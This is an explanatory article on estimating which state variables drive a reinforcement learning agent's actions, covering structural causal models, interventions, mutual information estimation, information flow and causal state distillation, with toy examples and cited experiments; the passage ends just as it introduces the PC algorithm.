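# Causal discovery and interventional explanation in reinforcement learning: estimating which variables drive an agent's actions

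## What does it mean for a variable to drive an agent's action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to earn reward by trial and error. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, steer robots and manage stock. The trained program is usually a neural network, and its actions come without explanations. People who rely on one want to know which features of a situation cause its actions, such as whether a driving program brakes because of a pedestrian or because of the zebra crossing the pedestrian is on. Some researchers study records of behaviour, either by measuring statistical dependence or by causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables influence which others. Others run experiments in which they change one feature, keep the rest fixed and observe the action.

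The program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their exchange as a cycle in which the environment presents a state, the agent selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. A state consists of state variables, which are measurable features such as a position, a speed or a colour. The policy is the rule the agent uses to select actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state, though many trained policies output just one action.

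Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward of an episode. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes three steps later adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can read the factor as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

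Reward shapes the policy during training. Once training stops, the action depends only on the policy's inputs and chance. "Why did the agent brake?" can therefore mean either "How did training produce a policy that brakes in such situations?" or "Given this policy, what in the present situation led to the braking?" Explanations in terms of state variables answer the second question.

### The loop as a causal graph

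The word "state" often covers several things at once. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, makes the shortcut explicit: where the observation reveals everything relevant about the world, one symbol can stand for the observation, the world's hidden state and the agent's internal state. That is convenient for designing algorithms and unhelpful for asking about causes, since a cause may sit in any one of the three. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from DeepMind, keep them apart. Their loop has a world state w, an observation o, a memory m and an action a, each with its own equation:

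| Variable | Equation | The arrows into it belong to |
|---|---|---|
| World state | wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω) | the world |
| Observation | oₜ = O(wₜ, ω) | the world |
| Memory | mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω) | the policy |
| Action | aₜ = A(mₜ, ω) | the policy |

The symbol ω is the random seed, from which a simulation draws all its chance events. Given the seed, the whole run is deterministic. As a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, one turn of the loop is

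wₜ → oₜ → mₜ → aₜ → wₜ₊₁

with two more arrows alongside, wₜ → wₜ₊₁ and mₜ → mₜ₊₁. Unrolled over time like this, the loop contains no circle. A feature of the world can reach the action only through an observation, either the present one or an earlier one that has left a trace.

The trace of an earlier cue need not be in the agent's memory, as an experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows. They trained two agents, one with a memory layer and one without, in a T-shaped maze where a grass or sand tile at the start marked which arm held the reward. The agents could see only one tile around them, so the cue was out of view by the time they reached the fork. Without intervention, both ended in the correct arm in at least 97.7% of runs. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall of the corridor just before the fork. The agent with memory still chose correctly in 99.6% of runs,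 but the agent without memory did so in only 10.7% after one cue and 0.4% after the other. It had been keeping to the wall that matched the cue, so its position encoded which cue it had seen.

The cue drove the choice in both agents. In one, the cue's influence passed from one memory state to the next within the policy. In the other, the cue affected an action that changed the environment, and the agent's observation of that change then affected its choice. Nobody could have distinguished the two agents by watching their behaviour without intervening.

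### Seeing, changing and imagining

The four equations above form a structural causal model. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, such a model has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable that gives its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The causal graph follows from the functions, with an arrow from each argument of a function to the variable whose value the function gives.

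An arrow in a causal graph allows one variable to directly influence another but doesn't guarantee that it does, because a function may ignore one of its arguments. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, since it rules out direct influence. This matters more for agents than for most systems because every input of a policy network has an arrow into the action by construction, and the network may have learned to ignore any of them.

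An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. In the model, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. X drives an action if the action, or its probability, differs between do(X = x) and do(X = x′) for some pair of values x and x′.

A toy case shows how far this can lie from prediction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a function of two binary inputs that simply returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with data in which the two inputs are always equal. The two-signal controller is a slightly looser version. Let signal S1 be a pressure sensor that reads high (1) or low (0), let S2 be a warning lamp wired to the sensor, and let the action A be opening a valve (1) or leaving it shut (0). The policy receives both signals and has learned to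 use one:

- S1 = 1 or 0 with equal probability
- S2 = S1, except that the lamp shows the wrong value in 1% of steps
- A = S1

One can put three kinds of question to this agent, and Bareinboim and colleagues label the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining.

The lamp is strongly associated with the valve, which opens in 99% of the steps where the lamp is on, so P(A = 1 | S2 = 1) = 0.99. If an engineer switches the lamp on by hand, this intervention removes the equation for S2 but leaves S1 a coin flip, so P(A = 1 | do(S2 = 1)) = 0.5, the same as under do(S2 = 0). Intervening on the sensor instead moves the probability that the valve opens from 0 to 1.

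A counterfactual question is about one particular case. Suppose that in one step both signals were on and the valve opened. Would it have opened if the lamp had been off? To find out, we keep the noise at the values it had in that step, replace the equation for S2 with one that sets the lamp to off, and recompute. The sensor still reads high, so the valve still opens.

S2 therefore predicts the action almost perfectly but does not cause it. Whether S2 counts as "important" depends on which technical definition is used. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) collects the definitions under which a feature counts as irrelevant and works out when they agree. S2 is marginally relevant because, taken alone, it carries information about the action A. Their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other, is above zero. S2 is conditionally irrelevant because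 it adds no information once S1 is known. It is also functionally irrelevant, because the policy's formula does not depend on it, and causally irrelevant.

Without the 1% of faults, S1 would be conditionally irrelevant too, because the lamp would give the same information as the sensor, and the rules A = S1 and A = S2 would fit the logs equally well. Raskutti and colleagues have to rule this out by explicitly assuming non-redundancy before they can prove that the conditional and functional senses coincide. The wider condition, positivity, requires every combination of values needed for an estimate to occur in the data, and agents that act competently in a regular world tend to violate it.

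Sometimes no amount of observation can show which agent is driving the other's actions, but a single intervention can provide evidence. In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, a red and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads with a random step and the other copies it, except that 10% of the time the copier's step is random. From observation alone, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5, since both hypotheses imply the same frequencies. When the researchers forced red to step left, that probability rose to 0.823 if blue went right and fell to 0.361 if blue also went left.

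The push works because it cuts the forced variable off from whatever normally sets it, and random assignment does this systematically. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned variable is statistically independent of the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on that outcome, provided that the experimenter uses every value of interest and that setting a value has the same consequences as finding it. If the lamp is flipped at random for a few hundred steps, its correlation with the valve disappears.

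### Direct and total effects

Suppose instead that S2 is the coin flip and S1 copies it with a 1% error rate. The policy is still A = S1, and the logs are statistically identical to those from before. But because S1 now copies S2, switching S2 from off to on by hand raises the probability that the valve opens from 0.01 to 0.99. The effect of S2 on the action is therefore 0.98 instead of zero.

Whether S2 drives the action in the rewired plant depends on whether we mean its direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect of a variable is the change in action when someone alters that input to the policy and holds the other inputs fixed. The total effect is the change in action when someone alters the variable in the world and lets everything it influences adjust. In the rewired plant, S2 has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of 0.98. In the original plant, both are zero. The direct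 effect depends only on the policy's arrows, while the total effect also depends on the world's arrows.

The distinction between direct and total effects predates its use on agents. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly. Someone who wants a stable biological fact should ask for the direct effect, while someone choosing a treatment policy for a population may need the total effect. Researchers who explain agents face the same choice, and they disagree over whether an explanation of an agent's policy should include a variable's influence through other state variables.

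Unless the policy is linear, the direct effect of an input depends on the values at which the other inputs are held fixed. For example, if a policy opens the valve only when both the lamp and the sensor are on, flipping the sensor changes the action only when the lamp is held on. Pearl calls the effect the controlled direct effect when the analyst chooses the values of the other variables. His natural direct effect instead holds them at the values they would have under the reference value of the variable in question. This is hard to measure for a drug, because it would require observing the same patient both treated and untreated. With a policy network, we can change one input in a recorded state, leave the others as recorded, and run the network again. The difference in output is the natural direct effect for that case.

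A total effect must be defined by timing as well as value, because changing a variable may leave the next action the same but alter one fifty steps later. The outcome of interest is also often a stretch of behaviour. Déletang and colleagues placed agents in a room with a key, a reward, and a door between them that was sometimes open. One agent had trained with the door both open and closed, the other only with it closed, and both nearly always got the reward. When the researchers set the door themselves, the agent trained under both conditions picked up the key in 99.8% of runs with the door closed and 51.3% with it open. The other agent picked it up in 99.8% and 99.6% of runs, respectively. The state of the door therefore had a total effect on key collection of about 0.49 in the first agent and almost none in the second.

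### What is left to discover in a network that anyone can read

A policy's inputs are known, and they clearly cause its output. Janzing and colleagues concede that treating an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output "seems trivial", but they insist on it in order to separate the numbers that go into the algorithm from the features of the object those numbers describe. A game-playing agent, for example, may take in tens of thousands of pixel values, but people want its actions explained in terms of the ball, its speed and the opponent rather than individual pixels. Those features are patterns across many pixels and several frames. No part of the network is labelled as representing them, and even the people who trained the policy don't know which of them it responds to.

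Replacing the pixels with named variables helps less than one might hope. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reprints a policy for the video game Pong produced in 2024 by INSIGHT, a system by Luo and colleagues. The policy is a set of formulas over the positions of the ball and the two paddles. One of the scores for moving up has around twenty terms, many of them squares and products. The largest coefficient on the agent's own paddle is −8.2, the largest on the opponent's is 2.2, and the ball's coefficients are 0.063 and −0.085.

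Judging by its coefficients, this agent hardly follows the ball. But the opponent's paddle spends most of a game of Pong chasing the ball, so in play, a policy that relies on the paddle's position will look much like one that tracks the ball. Even though every coefficient is visible, it takes an experiment that separates the ball from the paddle to find out what the agent does when their positions differ.

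Sometimes the variable of interest is not one of the agent's inputs. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small network that plays a game of dropping shapes into buckets according to a hidden rule. There are two possible rules, chosen so that any move accepted under one is rejected under the other, and the network receives only accept-or-reject feedback. If the trained policy behaves as though it had worked out the rule, then the rule in force is a good candidate for what drives its moves, even though it appears only as a pattern in the history of play.

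Someone has to propose such variables. In the method of Déletang and colleagues, a human analyst does this by forming hypotheses such as "the agent prefers green over red apples", work they describe as laborious and dependent on ingenuity. Arbitrary interventions also require variables that can be set independently of each other. The ball's position, the paddle's position and the distance between them don't meet this requirement together, because nobody can change the distance while holding both positions fixed.

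### What an analyst can get hold of

Which of these questions have answers in practice depends on access, and there are roughly three grades of it.

With logs only, the analyst has states, actions and rewards recorded without intervening on the agent. These logs can answer questions about association, but causal questions also require assumptions about the graph. In 10,000 steps of the two-signal controller, the lamp and the sensor would disagree in about 100, and the valve would follow the sensor in all of them. If the analyst already knows that the policy has only these two inputs, this shows that the valve responds to the sensor rather than the lamp. If the policy might also receive a third, unrecorded signal, the 100 steps are weaker evidence, because that signal could be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together though neither affects the other.

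An analyst who can choose the policy's inputs can measure direct effects. The controller has four possible inputs, so four queries describe it completely. Thirty binary signals would require over a billion queries, so with realistic inputs the analyst has to test a selection. Some of the selected inputs will be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the agent met in training, and the agent's responses to them may be a poor guide to its ordinary behavior. For an agent with memory, the analyst must also supply a history or set the memory directly. Querying the policy alone cannot measure total effects, because the original plant and the rewired one contain the same policy, so its responses cannot distinguish them.

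Estimating total effects also requires the world's equations, which in practice means a simulator that the analyst can reset and edit. Déletang and colleagues used one that could rewind a run to any moment, change the state or the random seed there, and run a new branch from that point. Such a simulator also lets the analyst run counterfactuals by returning to the moment in question, keeping the seed, changing one thing, and observing the result. Analysts cannot do this with an agent at work in the physical world, and the owner of a proprietary system may not allow it.

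The same researchers tried to answer a counterfactual question without rewinding. An unknown agent had entered whichever of two identical rooms had an open gate and picked up a red pill rather than a green one. They asked whether it would have taken red had the other gate been open. They trained two stand-in agents, one rewarded for red pills and one for green, and assumed the unknown agent was equally likely to resemble either. After the one observed choice, the probability that it resembled the red-rewarded agent rose to 99.6%, and the probability that it would have taken red in the other room was 99.2%. These figures depend on the choice of reference agents, and the researchers acknowledge that no meaningful counterfactual is available without a suitable population of them. An agent that just takes the nearest pill would have fitted the observation equally well, but it might have taken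 a green pill in the other room.

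## What does the mutual information between state and action measure?

A researcher who has only logs can still measure how strongly each state variable is associated with the action, usually by computing their mutual information. This measure responds to any form of dependence, not just the linear trends that a correlation coefficient picks up. It is expressed in bits whether the variables are colours, distances or button presses.

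The definition starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before we look at it:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 16 equally likely actions has 4 bits, and an action that never varies has none. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once we know S. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

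I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

Mutual information is zero exactly when the state S and the action A are statistically independent. It is also symmetric, I(S;A) = I(A;S), so it doesn't show which of the two influences the other.

Conditional mutual information, I(S;A|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|S,Z), measures how much knowing the state S reduces uncertainty about the action A when a third variable Z is already known. A value of zero means that S gives no further information about A once Z is known. Many causal discovery algorithms use such zeros to decide where arrows can go in the causal graph.

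### The controller in bits

In the earlier two-signal controller, the valve copies the sensor (A = S1) and the lamp S2 only displays the sensor's reading. Here we assume the lamp is wrong in 5% of steps instead of 1%, to make the numbers easier to see.

The sensor's two readings are equally likely, so the valve has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the sensor reading removes all of that uncertainty, so I(S1;A) = 1 bit. Predicting the valve from the lamp alone gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits of entropy, so I(S2;A) = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. By this measure, the lamp appears 71% as important as the sensor, even though only the sensor affects the valve.

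Conditioning on the other signal ranks the two correctly. Once we know the sensor reading, the lamp adds no information about the action, so I(S2;A|S1) = 0, while I(S1;A|S2) = 0.29 bits. But conditioning also cuts the sensor's score by more than two thirds, even though the sensor is still the only thing that moves the valve. The 0.29 bits come from the few steps in which the two signals differ. If the lamp fails in 1% of steps, the sensor's score is 0.08 bits, and if the lamp never fails, the score is zero.

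| | A = S1, lamp wrong 5% of the time | A = S1, lamp always right | A = S1 xor S2, independent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(S1;A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I(S2;A) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| I(S1;A\|S2) | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| I(S2;A\|S1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the lamp were perfect, an analyst who discarded every variable with a conditional score of zero would discard both signals and have no explanation of the valve.

The last column shows the opposite failure. The policy opens the valve when exactly one of the two signals is on (the "exclusive or" rule), and each signal is independently on half the time. Knowing either signal alone leaves the chance that the valve opens at one half, so each signal has zero mutual information with the action, although the two together determine it completely.

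The joint score I(S1,S2;A) is 1 bit in all three columns. We can always split it into the score of one variable plus what the other adds, but the split depends on which comes first. In the first column, starting with the sensor gives 1 + 0 bits, and starting with the lamp gives 0.71 + 0.29 bits. The logs provide no basis for choosing either order.

### Why a deterministic policy scores the entropy of its actions

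Many trained policies are deterministic. If S includes everything such a policy uses, including its memory, then S determines the action, so H(A|S) = 0 and I(S;A) = H(A). The mutual information then depends only on how varied the actions are. If a driving agent chooses only whether to brake, and brakes in half of all steps, the mutual information is 1 bit whether it brakes for pedestrians or for shadows.

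Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) used this identity in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*. They ran deterministic versions of four trained agents on eight simulated movement tasks, such as walking and swimming, and divided the reward each agent earned by the entropy of its actions. An agent trained to make its action sequences predictable earned the most reward per bit in five of the eight tasks. Reward per bit is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but it does not identify which joint angles or speeds the agents were using.

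Those tasks have continuous actions. When a continuous action is an exact function of a continuous state, the true mutual information is typically infinite, because the state determines the action with unlimited precision. Any finite figure then depends on the resolution or units used to measure the actions.

A variable's score also depends on how often the variable changes. Suppose the sensor reads high in only 1% of steps and the valve still copies it. The sensor still fully determines the valve, but H(A) is now 0.08 bits, so the sensor's score is also 0.08 bits. An emergency signal that always stops the machine but rarely comes on will therefore rank near the bottom by mutual information.

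### Estimating it from a finite log

All of these figures assume known probabilities, but a log supplies only a finite sample. The simplest estimate, which counts how often each state and action occur together, can be far too high. If every state in the log occurs just once, each one appears to determine its action, so the computed H(A|S) is zero. A policy that ignored the state and tossed a coin would then have an estimated mutual information of one bit, when the true value is zero. Grouping states into coarse bins reduces this error but loses detail.

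Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced the bins with distances between data points. For each logged pair (x, y), their method finds the k nearest other pairs and notes how far away they lie. It then counts how many points fall within that distance in x alone, nₓ, and in y alone, n_y. If the variables are independent, most points that are close in x are far apart in y, so the counts come out large. If the variables depend strongly on each other, the same points are close in both, and the counts stay near k. One version of the formula is

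I ≈ ψ(k) − 1/k − ⟨ψ(nₓ) + ψ(n_y)⟩ + ψ(N)

where N is the number of points, the angle brackets denote an average over points, and ψ is the digamma function, which for large numbers is close to the natural logarithm. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For independent variables the estimates came out at zero, up to chance fluctuations, in every case that Kraskov and colleagues tried. That is a useful property when the question is whether a variable matters at all.

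The method gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives a bound on its bias that shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the total number of dimensions of x and y. At that rate, halving the bias takes 4 times as much data when d is 2 and about 1,000 times as much when d is 10.

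Repeated data points are also a problem. According to *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of gas clouds in space, they make the distance to the nearest neighbour zero, which sends the entropy estimate to minus infinity. Agents' logs contain many repeats because episodes often restart from the same position and a button has only a few settings. One remedy is to add a little noise to the data.

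Neural estimators train a network to give high scores f(x, y) to pairs that occurred together and low scores to shuffled pairs. The average score of the real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^f over the shuffled pairs, can never exceed the true mutual information, so training maximizes this lower bound. The average of e^f is hard to estimate because a very rare shuffled pair with a very high score can dominate it, and a finite sample will probably not contain that pair.

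*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no better bound can avoid this problem. If a procedure produces a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with probability at least 0.99 for any data distribution, then on N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, that lower bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. For 10,000 samples, this limit is about 23 nats, or 34 bits.

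The proof compares two distributions. The first has a long tail of rare values, and the second spreads that tail's probability evenly over a finite list whose length is a multiple of N². In N draws from either, probably no tail value appears twice, so the pattern of repeats in the sample doesn't distinguish the two. The second distribution's entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A procedure that must give a valid lower bound on the second distribution's entropy therefore can't safely report more than that for the first. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

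This ceiling rarely matters for actions, since an action chosen from 16 options can share at most 4 bits with the state. It becomes serious when both variables can carry a lot of information, such as two consecutive images. McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, training each on batches of 128 samples. One popular neural estimator returned 34.6 nats. Another returned 4.85, the logarithm of the batch size. Their own estimator, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another and is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound, returned 104.2. However, they tuned every estimator using the true value, which is unknown in practice.

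The same estimator gave 120 bits of shared information between related news articles and −2.4 bits between shuffled ones, for which the true value is close to zero and can't be negative. An error of 2.4 bits is small compared with 120 bits, but it is more than twice the valve's total entropy.

Later work has identified when estimation succeeds. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that neural estimators need data with few underlying dimensions, a sufficiently expressive network and enough samples, and recommends repeating the estimate on subsets of the data to check for drift. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that no method was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods still performed best with few dimensions, little shared information and small samples, but failed on raw high-dimensional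 data. Holmes and Nemenman (2019) note in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* that universally good estimators provably do not exist. Estimation is therefore probably manageable for an agent with a handful of named state variables and a few actions, but not for one that acts on raw pixels, unless the images are compressed first.

### Information in an agent's learned representations

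Trained agents compress their images. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what information remains. The agents they studied have an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which predicts the return and guides the actor's training. Each uses a representation Z, a list of numbers that a network computes from the image. The actor and critic can share one representation or have separate ones.

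The researchers trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and applied the nearest-neighbour method. The table shows how each quantity changes when a standard agent has separate representations instead of a shared one. Z′ is the representation one step later.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in, I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
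| the return from that step on, I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two steps, I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |
| the next representation, I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |

The pattern makes sense if the actor and the critic each keep the information their own task requires. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Its actor needs to distinguish only two situations, "accept" and "reject", and the verdict on one part does not help predict the verdict on the next. The critic has to predict future reward, so it needs to keep track of how many parts remain.

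The 37% rise in the actor's information about the return is harder to explain, because nothing in the separate actor's training requires it to predict the return. The researchers therefore compared the information in the representation with the information in the observations. The shared representation retained 89.3% of what the observations contained about the return, and the separate actor's retained 90.1%, which is no real difference. The actor's information had risen because the agent was collecting different data. The critic had influenced the actor's training in a way that led the agent into situations where more information about the return was visible.

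These percentages also depend on the estimator's accuracy. Processing an observation can't add information, so the true retained share can't exceed 100%, but Garcin and colleagues had to impose that cap by hand because their method sometimes underestimated the information in high-dimensional observations. With their settings of k = 3 and 4,096 time steps, the formula above can't return more than about 10 bits, however much information two successive images share.

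### From observing to intervening

Mutual information ignores the order of events, and transfer entropy is an attempt to use that order. The transfer entropy from Y to X is the conditional mutual information between Y's past and X's next value, given X's own past. For an agent, the transfer entropy from states to actions measures how much past states help predict the next action once we know the earlier actions.

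Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use a small example to show why transfer entropy does not measure influence. Two cells start with opposite values, 0 and 1. In one system, each cell copies the other at every step. In the other, each cell ignores its neighbour and flips its own value. Both systems produce the same record, 01, 10, 01 and so on. Transfer entropy is zero in both because each cell's past already predicts its future perfectly, even though each cell in the copying system depends entirely on the other.

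Ay and Polani's alternative, information flow, keeps the form of mutual information but replaces observed probabilities with probabilities under intervention. The flow from X to A while someone holds Z fixed is

I(X → A | do(Z)) = Σ p(z) p(x|do(z)) p(a|do(x,z)) log₂ [ p(a|do(x,z)) / q(a|z) ]

where the sum runs over all values of z, x and a, and q(a|z) is the average of p(a|do(x,z)) over the values that X takes when someone sets Z to z. If we hold nothing fixed, Z drops out and the flow measures a total effect. If we hold every other variable fixed, it measures a direct effect. In the two-cell example, the flow is 1 bit when the cells copy each other and 0 when they flip themselves.

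We can now recompute the controller for the original plant and for the rewired one, in which the sensor copies the lamp, with a 5% error rate in both.

| | Mutual information, either plant | Flow, original plant | Flow, rewired plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 and A | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| S1 and A, with S2 known or held fixed | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| S2 and A, with S1 known or held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

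In the original plant, information flow correctly assigns zero to the lamp, and it still assigns one bit to the sensor when someone holds the lamp fixed. In the rewired plant, every flow equals the corresponding mutual information. Influence there runs in a single chain from lamp to sensor to valve, so observing a value supports the same predictions about later variables as setting it.

The third row, however, shows that information flow depends on the surroundings as well as the policy. It measures the sensor's direct effect with the lamp held fixed. The policy is A = S1 in both plants, but the flow is 1 bit in one and 0.29 bits in the other. The values differ because the factor p(x|do(z)) weights each sensor reading by how often it occurs while the lamp is held fixed. In the rewired plant, fixing the lamp mostly fixes the sensor too, and if the sensor copied the lamp perfectly, the flow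 would be zero. An analyst who wants to describe the policy alone has to choose the distribution of sensor readings.

The information flow also depends on how the system would behave in situations that may never occur. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y both copy the same coin flip and Z copies X. The conditional mutual information between X and Z given Y is zero, as with the perfect lamp, but the flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit. They then change the rule so that Z copies X only when X and Y agree, and is otherwise set by a separate coin flip. X and Y always agree in the logs, so the logs would look the same under either rule, but the flow drops to 0.31 bits.

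For the exclusive-or policy, scoring variables one at a time misses their influence even with interventions. Setting S1 by hand still leaves the valve open half the time, so the flow from S1 alone is zero. It rises to 1 bit only when S2 is also held fixed.

### Causal state distillation

Computing information flow requires either the structural causal model or experiments. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build some of the same ideas into training, so that an agent would learn which parts of its state are causes while it learned to act. Their method applies to tasks whose total reward is the sum of several kinds of reward. In the Atari game Gopher, for example, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. An encoder turns the image s into features. For each kind of reward i, a separate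 network then produces a mask, a set of weights that keeps some features and suppresses others. The remaining features, αᵢ, are supposed to be the causes of reward i, and the mask drawn over the image is the explanation.

Training combines four objectives, and only the first involves an explicit intervention. The researchers choose a factor they assume is non-causal, which in the Atari games is the displayed score, and train the encoder to produce nearly the same features when that factor changes. To change it, they split the image into spatial frequencies, blend the strengths of those frequencies with those from a randomly chosen image without a score, keep the original positions (the phase), and reassemble the image.

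The sufficiency objective minimises the error ‖Σᵢ Rᵢ(αᵢ, a) − r‖, so that the masked features and the action together predict the reward. The sparsity objective formally maximises the conditional entropy H(s|αᵢ), so that the features reveal as little as possible about the rest of the image, but in practice the method penalises large mask weights instead. The orthogonality objective minimises the mutual information I(αᵢ;αⱼ) between the features for different rewards, so that the masks do not all cover the same things.

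Of these, sufficiency is purely predictive: it concerns only what goes with reward in the data, so a perfect lamp would satisfy it just as well as the sensor. Sparsity and orthogonality are statistical preferences about the form of the answer, and orthogonality can favor a wrong answer, since two rewards may well share a cause.

The intervention on the score is real, but it changes the encoder's input rather than the game, and it enforces an assumption instead of testing it. The objective discourages the agent from using the displayed score, so it can't be used to detect whether the agent would otherwise have done so. Changing frequency strengths also alters the whole picture, not just the corner with the score.

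The method has two versions. In R-Mask, the masked features predict the reward while the policy still receives the full state, so the masks show which features predict reward, and these may not be the ones the policy uses. In Q-Mask, the networks that rate the possible actions receive only masked features. This gives a stronger but incomplete guarantee that the masks show what the policy uses. The mask is computed from the full state, so a suppressed feature can still affect the action by changing the mask.

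Lu and colleagues knew the correct masks for one task, in which an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. The state consists of six coordinates. The correct mask for the treasure reward includes the agent's and the treasure's coordinates, and the correct mask for the monster penalty includes the agent's and the monster's. The orthogonality objective penalises the overlap between the two masks. Q-Mask's average deviation score from the correct masks was 0.51 and R-Mask's was 1.91, where anything below 1 counts as good. R-Mask's treasure mask wrongly included the monster's coordinates.

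R-Mask nonetheless predicted the rewards well. With the treasure to the agent's right and the monster to its left, it predicted 2.00 for moving right and −1.90 for moving left. Its average return was 2, compared with 1.97 for Q-Mask. R-Mask would therefore have looked better than Q-Mask on either prediction or return, even though its masks were wrong.

On the Atari games, by contrast, the researchers preferred R-Mask. They found its pictures more distinct and freer of irrelevant objects, but they had to judge by eye because nobody knows the correct masks for these games. They also intervened on the policy's input to measure fidelity, the share of states in which the agent picks the same action from the masked state as from the full one. R-Mask achieved 84.6% on Gopher and 65.8% on MsPacman, so removing what the masks had marked as irrelevant changed the action in about 15% of states in Gopher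 and 34% in MsPacman. On MsPacman, dropping the sparsity and orthogonality objectives raised fidelity to 88.2%, but the masks then let nearly everything through, and a mask that lets everything through automatically scores 100%.

On MsPacman, Q-Mask's masks were almost entirely closed, with the masked state only 0.00034 times the size of the full state. The agent still scored 19.75, compared with 29.94 without the two extra objectives. This may be because features with small weights can still carry information. Multiplying a feature by 0.0003 leaves its mutual information with everything else unchanged, and a later layer of the network can multiply it back up.

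### Measuring the action's influence on the next state

Mutual information does have a straightforward causal reading when it is measured between an action and the state that follows. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) uses it to detect when a robot's action can affect an object, such as a block on a table. The measure is I(S′ⱼ;A | S = s), the mutual information between the action and the object's next state in a particular situation s. It closely resembles the quantities above, but it concerns the action's effect on the object rather than the causes of the action.

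Seitzer and colleagues make the measure causal by computing it as if the agent picked its action uniformly at random. If the block's next position then depends on the action, the action must be responsible, as with any random assignment. They also prove that if this dependence exists under one policy that gives every action some chance, it exists under all such policies.

A network trained on logged transitions predicts a normal distribution for the object's next position, given the state and the action. The measure is estimated from the network's predictions for 64 random actions, as the average difference between each prediction and the mixture of all 64. When the arm cannot reach the object, the predictions are identical and the score is zero.

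On a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object, the score distinguished situations with influence from those without it with an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A method based on a network's attention weights had an AUC of 0.46, and a record of whether the arm was touching the object had an AUC of 0.79. The correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step. When rewarded for reaching situations where it had influence, the agent reached a 60% success rate about four times faster than the same algorithm without the bonus.

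The measure identifies situations in which the agent can influence an object, rather than individual actions that do. If the arm is next to the block and moves away, the agent still counts as having influence, because another action would have moved the block. Seitzer and colleagues assume that the state is fully observed and already divided into objects. They report that their networks sometimes failed to learn that actions had any effect on objects.

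An agent can easily take random actions because it produces its actions itself. Measuring what drives an agent's actions in the same way would require random values for the state variables, which ordinary logs don't contain. To compute perturbation scores, researchers create these values artificially by altering the policy's inputs and rerunning the network.

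## Can causal structure be recovered from logs of behaviour?

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer causal structure without randomised values. They search a log for conditional independences, where conditional mutual information is zero, and work out which causal graphs could have produced them. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on a graph of four unnamed variables, which we can treat as a model of an agent that manages stock.

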